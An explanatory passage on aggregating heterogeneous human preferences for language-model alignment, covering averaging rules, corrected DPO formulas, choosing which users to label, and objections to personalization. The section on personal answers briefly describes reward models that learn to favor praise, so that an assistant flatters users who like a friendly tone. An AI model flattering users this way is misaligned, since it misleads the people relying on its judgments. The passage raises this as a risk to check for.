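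### Why the average needs to know who voted

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, object to the worst-off rule because comparisons reveal only differences between scores. If we subtracted 3 from every benefit of the 40 raters in the table, they would vote exactly as before, but the worst-off rule would pick A instead of C. The averages would all fall by 1.2, so their order would not change. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem, and they take the plain average as the natural choice.

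A developer could answer by fixing a common zero, for instance by asking people which responses they would find unacceptable. The average also assumes that people who choose more consistently have stronger preferences. A group's scores are spread further apart when its members choose more consistently, so that group counts for more in the average, whether or not its members care more. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

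In one example from Shirali and colleagues, the rules give different results. One third of users strongly favor long summaries (rewards of 4 for long, 1 for medium and 0 for short), another third have the rewards for long and short swapped, and the last third mildly prefer medium summaries (1, against 0 for the others). The average reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but the Borda score puts medium first, with about 50.3% of the votes against either alternative. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion," but the worst-off rule would also choose the medium summary, because it is the only length with a reward above 0 for every user.

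In practice, as with the college chatbot, the average can't be calculated from anonymous votes, even if people choose partly at random. Suppose 45% of votes favor a warm reply over a plain one. All users could slightly prefer the plain reply, with a score gap of 0.2, or a fifth of them could strongly prefer the warm one, by 5, while the rest mildly prefer the plain one, by 0.78. The Bradley-Terry model gives 45% in both cases, but the average favors the plain reply in the first and the warm reply in the second. Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues to a wide range of choice models.

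Knowing that two votes came from the same person helps, even without knowing who it was. If users answered twice independently, 20% would choose the warm reply both times in the first case and 28% in the second. Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of judgments by the same person, which may concern different prompts, and use it to estimate V, the variance of the score gap across users. They then correct the formula used in direct preference optimization (DPO):

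share preferring a response ≈ σ(m) + ½ × σ″(m) × V

Here m is the average score gap, about 0.38 in the second case, and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. In that case, 45% of users prefer the warm reply. The uncorrected formula predicts 59%, and the corrected one predicts 47%.

The correction is approximate. An exact method exists if someone from every type of user judges every pair, but it uses only the pairs on which all the types agree. When they agree, the odds that they chose one response rather than the other equal exp(sum of the types' score gaps), which depends only on the average gap and the number of types. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any DPO-style loss that finds the right policy, given enough data, must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average their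 scores, which uses all the data but takes more resources.

A test of the unanimous-pairs method used Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text respectively. The policy trained with this method ranked 71.7% of test pairs in the same order as the average reward, compared with 67.4% for a policy trained with ordinary DPO.

### Whom to ask

Developers who want to know how groups differ have to decide whose judgments to pay for. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who has a language model predict most users' choices and can afford human labels for only some. The model predicts some people's choices less accurately than others'. If the developer buys labels only where they most improve average accuracy, some people's preferences may stay badly represented in the training data.

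Their method values each possible question by roughly

expected gain in accuracy × the person's priority × (current accuracy + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

where accuracy is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels for that person. With ρ at 1, the last factor disappears. With ρ at −5, which they also tested, an equal gain counts about 2.5 times as much for someone whose accuracy is 0.7 as for someone at 0.9. The priority lets an application favor certain users, such as students who want guiding questions in a tutoring program.

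Ding and colleagues obtained true labels for 20% of comparisons, giving priority to a chosen group and to poorly represented people. This closed 75% to 86% of the gap between policies trained only on predicted labels and policies trained only on true ones. But the "true" labels in those training runs came from synthetic role-played characters. The researchers used real survey answers from four regions only to test which questions to ask. The method protects people from being misrepresented in the data, which is a different aim from giving the worst-off group better answers.

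### Objections to personal answers

A reward model fitted to someone who always prefers praise will favor praise. The usual solution is to personalize only within limits, so that preferences a developer has good reason to discount don't shape the answer. The Community Alignment researchers likewise don't recommend steering a model toward any and all preferences. If personalization can adjust only the weights on shortness and warmth, no choice of weights will make an assistant call a bad business plan good.

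Learned components have no names, however. Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4 describe PReF's components from their highest- and lowest-scoring responses, and got sensible labels such as "Informal vs. Formal," but they had built the data from traits like these. A component learned from real votes could mix warmth with agreement, and users who like a friendly tone would then also get flattery. A developer could check for this by scoring warm replies that disagree with the user.

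Personalization can also turn into stereotyping. If 60% of users over 60 liked formal notes, an assistant that chose tone by age would choose the wrong one for the other 40%. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that people in the same demographic group often differ a great deal, and recommend using group labels to define and audit a population, not to assume a typical member's view. They show why audits need the labels with an example in which two equally large groups choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. The model's overall prediction of 50% is correct, even though its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

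LoRe and PReF avoid demographic labels by learning from each user's own choices. They can still fail people with rare tastes, because a new user's scores must be a combination of components learned from other people. If nobody in the training data cared about dialect, no weighting of those components can represent a user who does.

Learning from a user's choices raises a privacy question because the assistant has to keep a record of them. For style, it could keep only two or three weights for length and tone, which reveal less than a history of conversations, and the user could see them, reset them or store them on their own device. In the training data, a random code for each person is enough for Shirali and colleagues' correction, which only requires knowing that two judgments came from the same person. The privacy risk grows if the components cover politics or religion, because the weights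 would then amount to a profile of the user's beliefs.

People may also lose shared standards if everyone gets a different answer. Shirali and colleagues accept that one policy for everyone may be better where a common notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Two people who ask about the same tax rule can reasonably get answers of different lengths, but both answers should give the same tax rate. Wu and Bodhwani add that predicting each person's preferences well doesn't show that a system represents the range of views in a population.

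Many answers also have more than one reader. A notice to all employees can't match everyone's taste, so someone still has to choose a compromise, perhaps with a jury like Freedman's. Even the note declining Thursday's meeting has two readers, the sender and the host. An assistant that has learned the sender's taste for brevity will write note A, but the host, who took no part in the comparisons, may find it curt.
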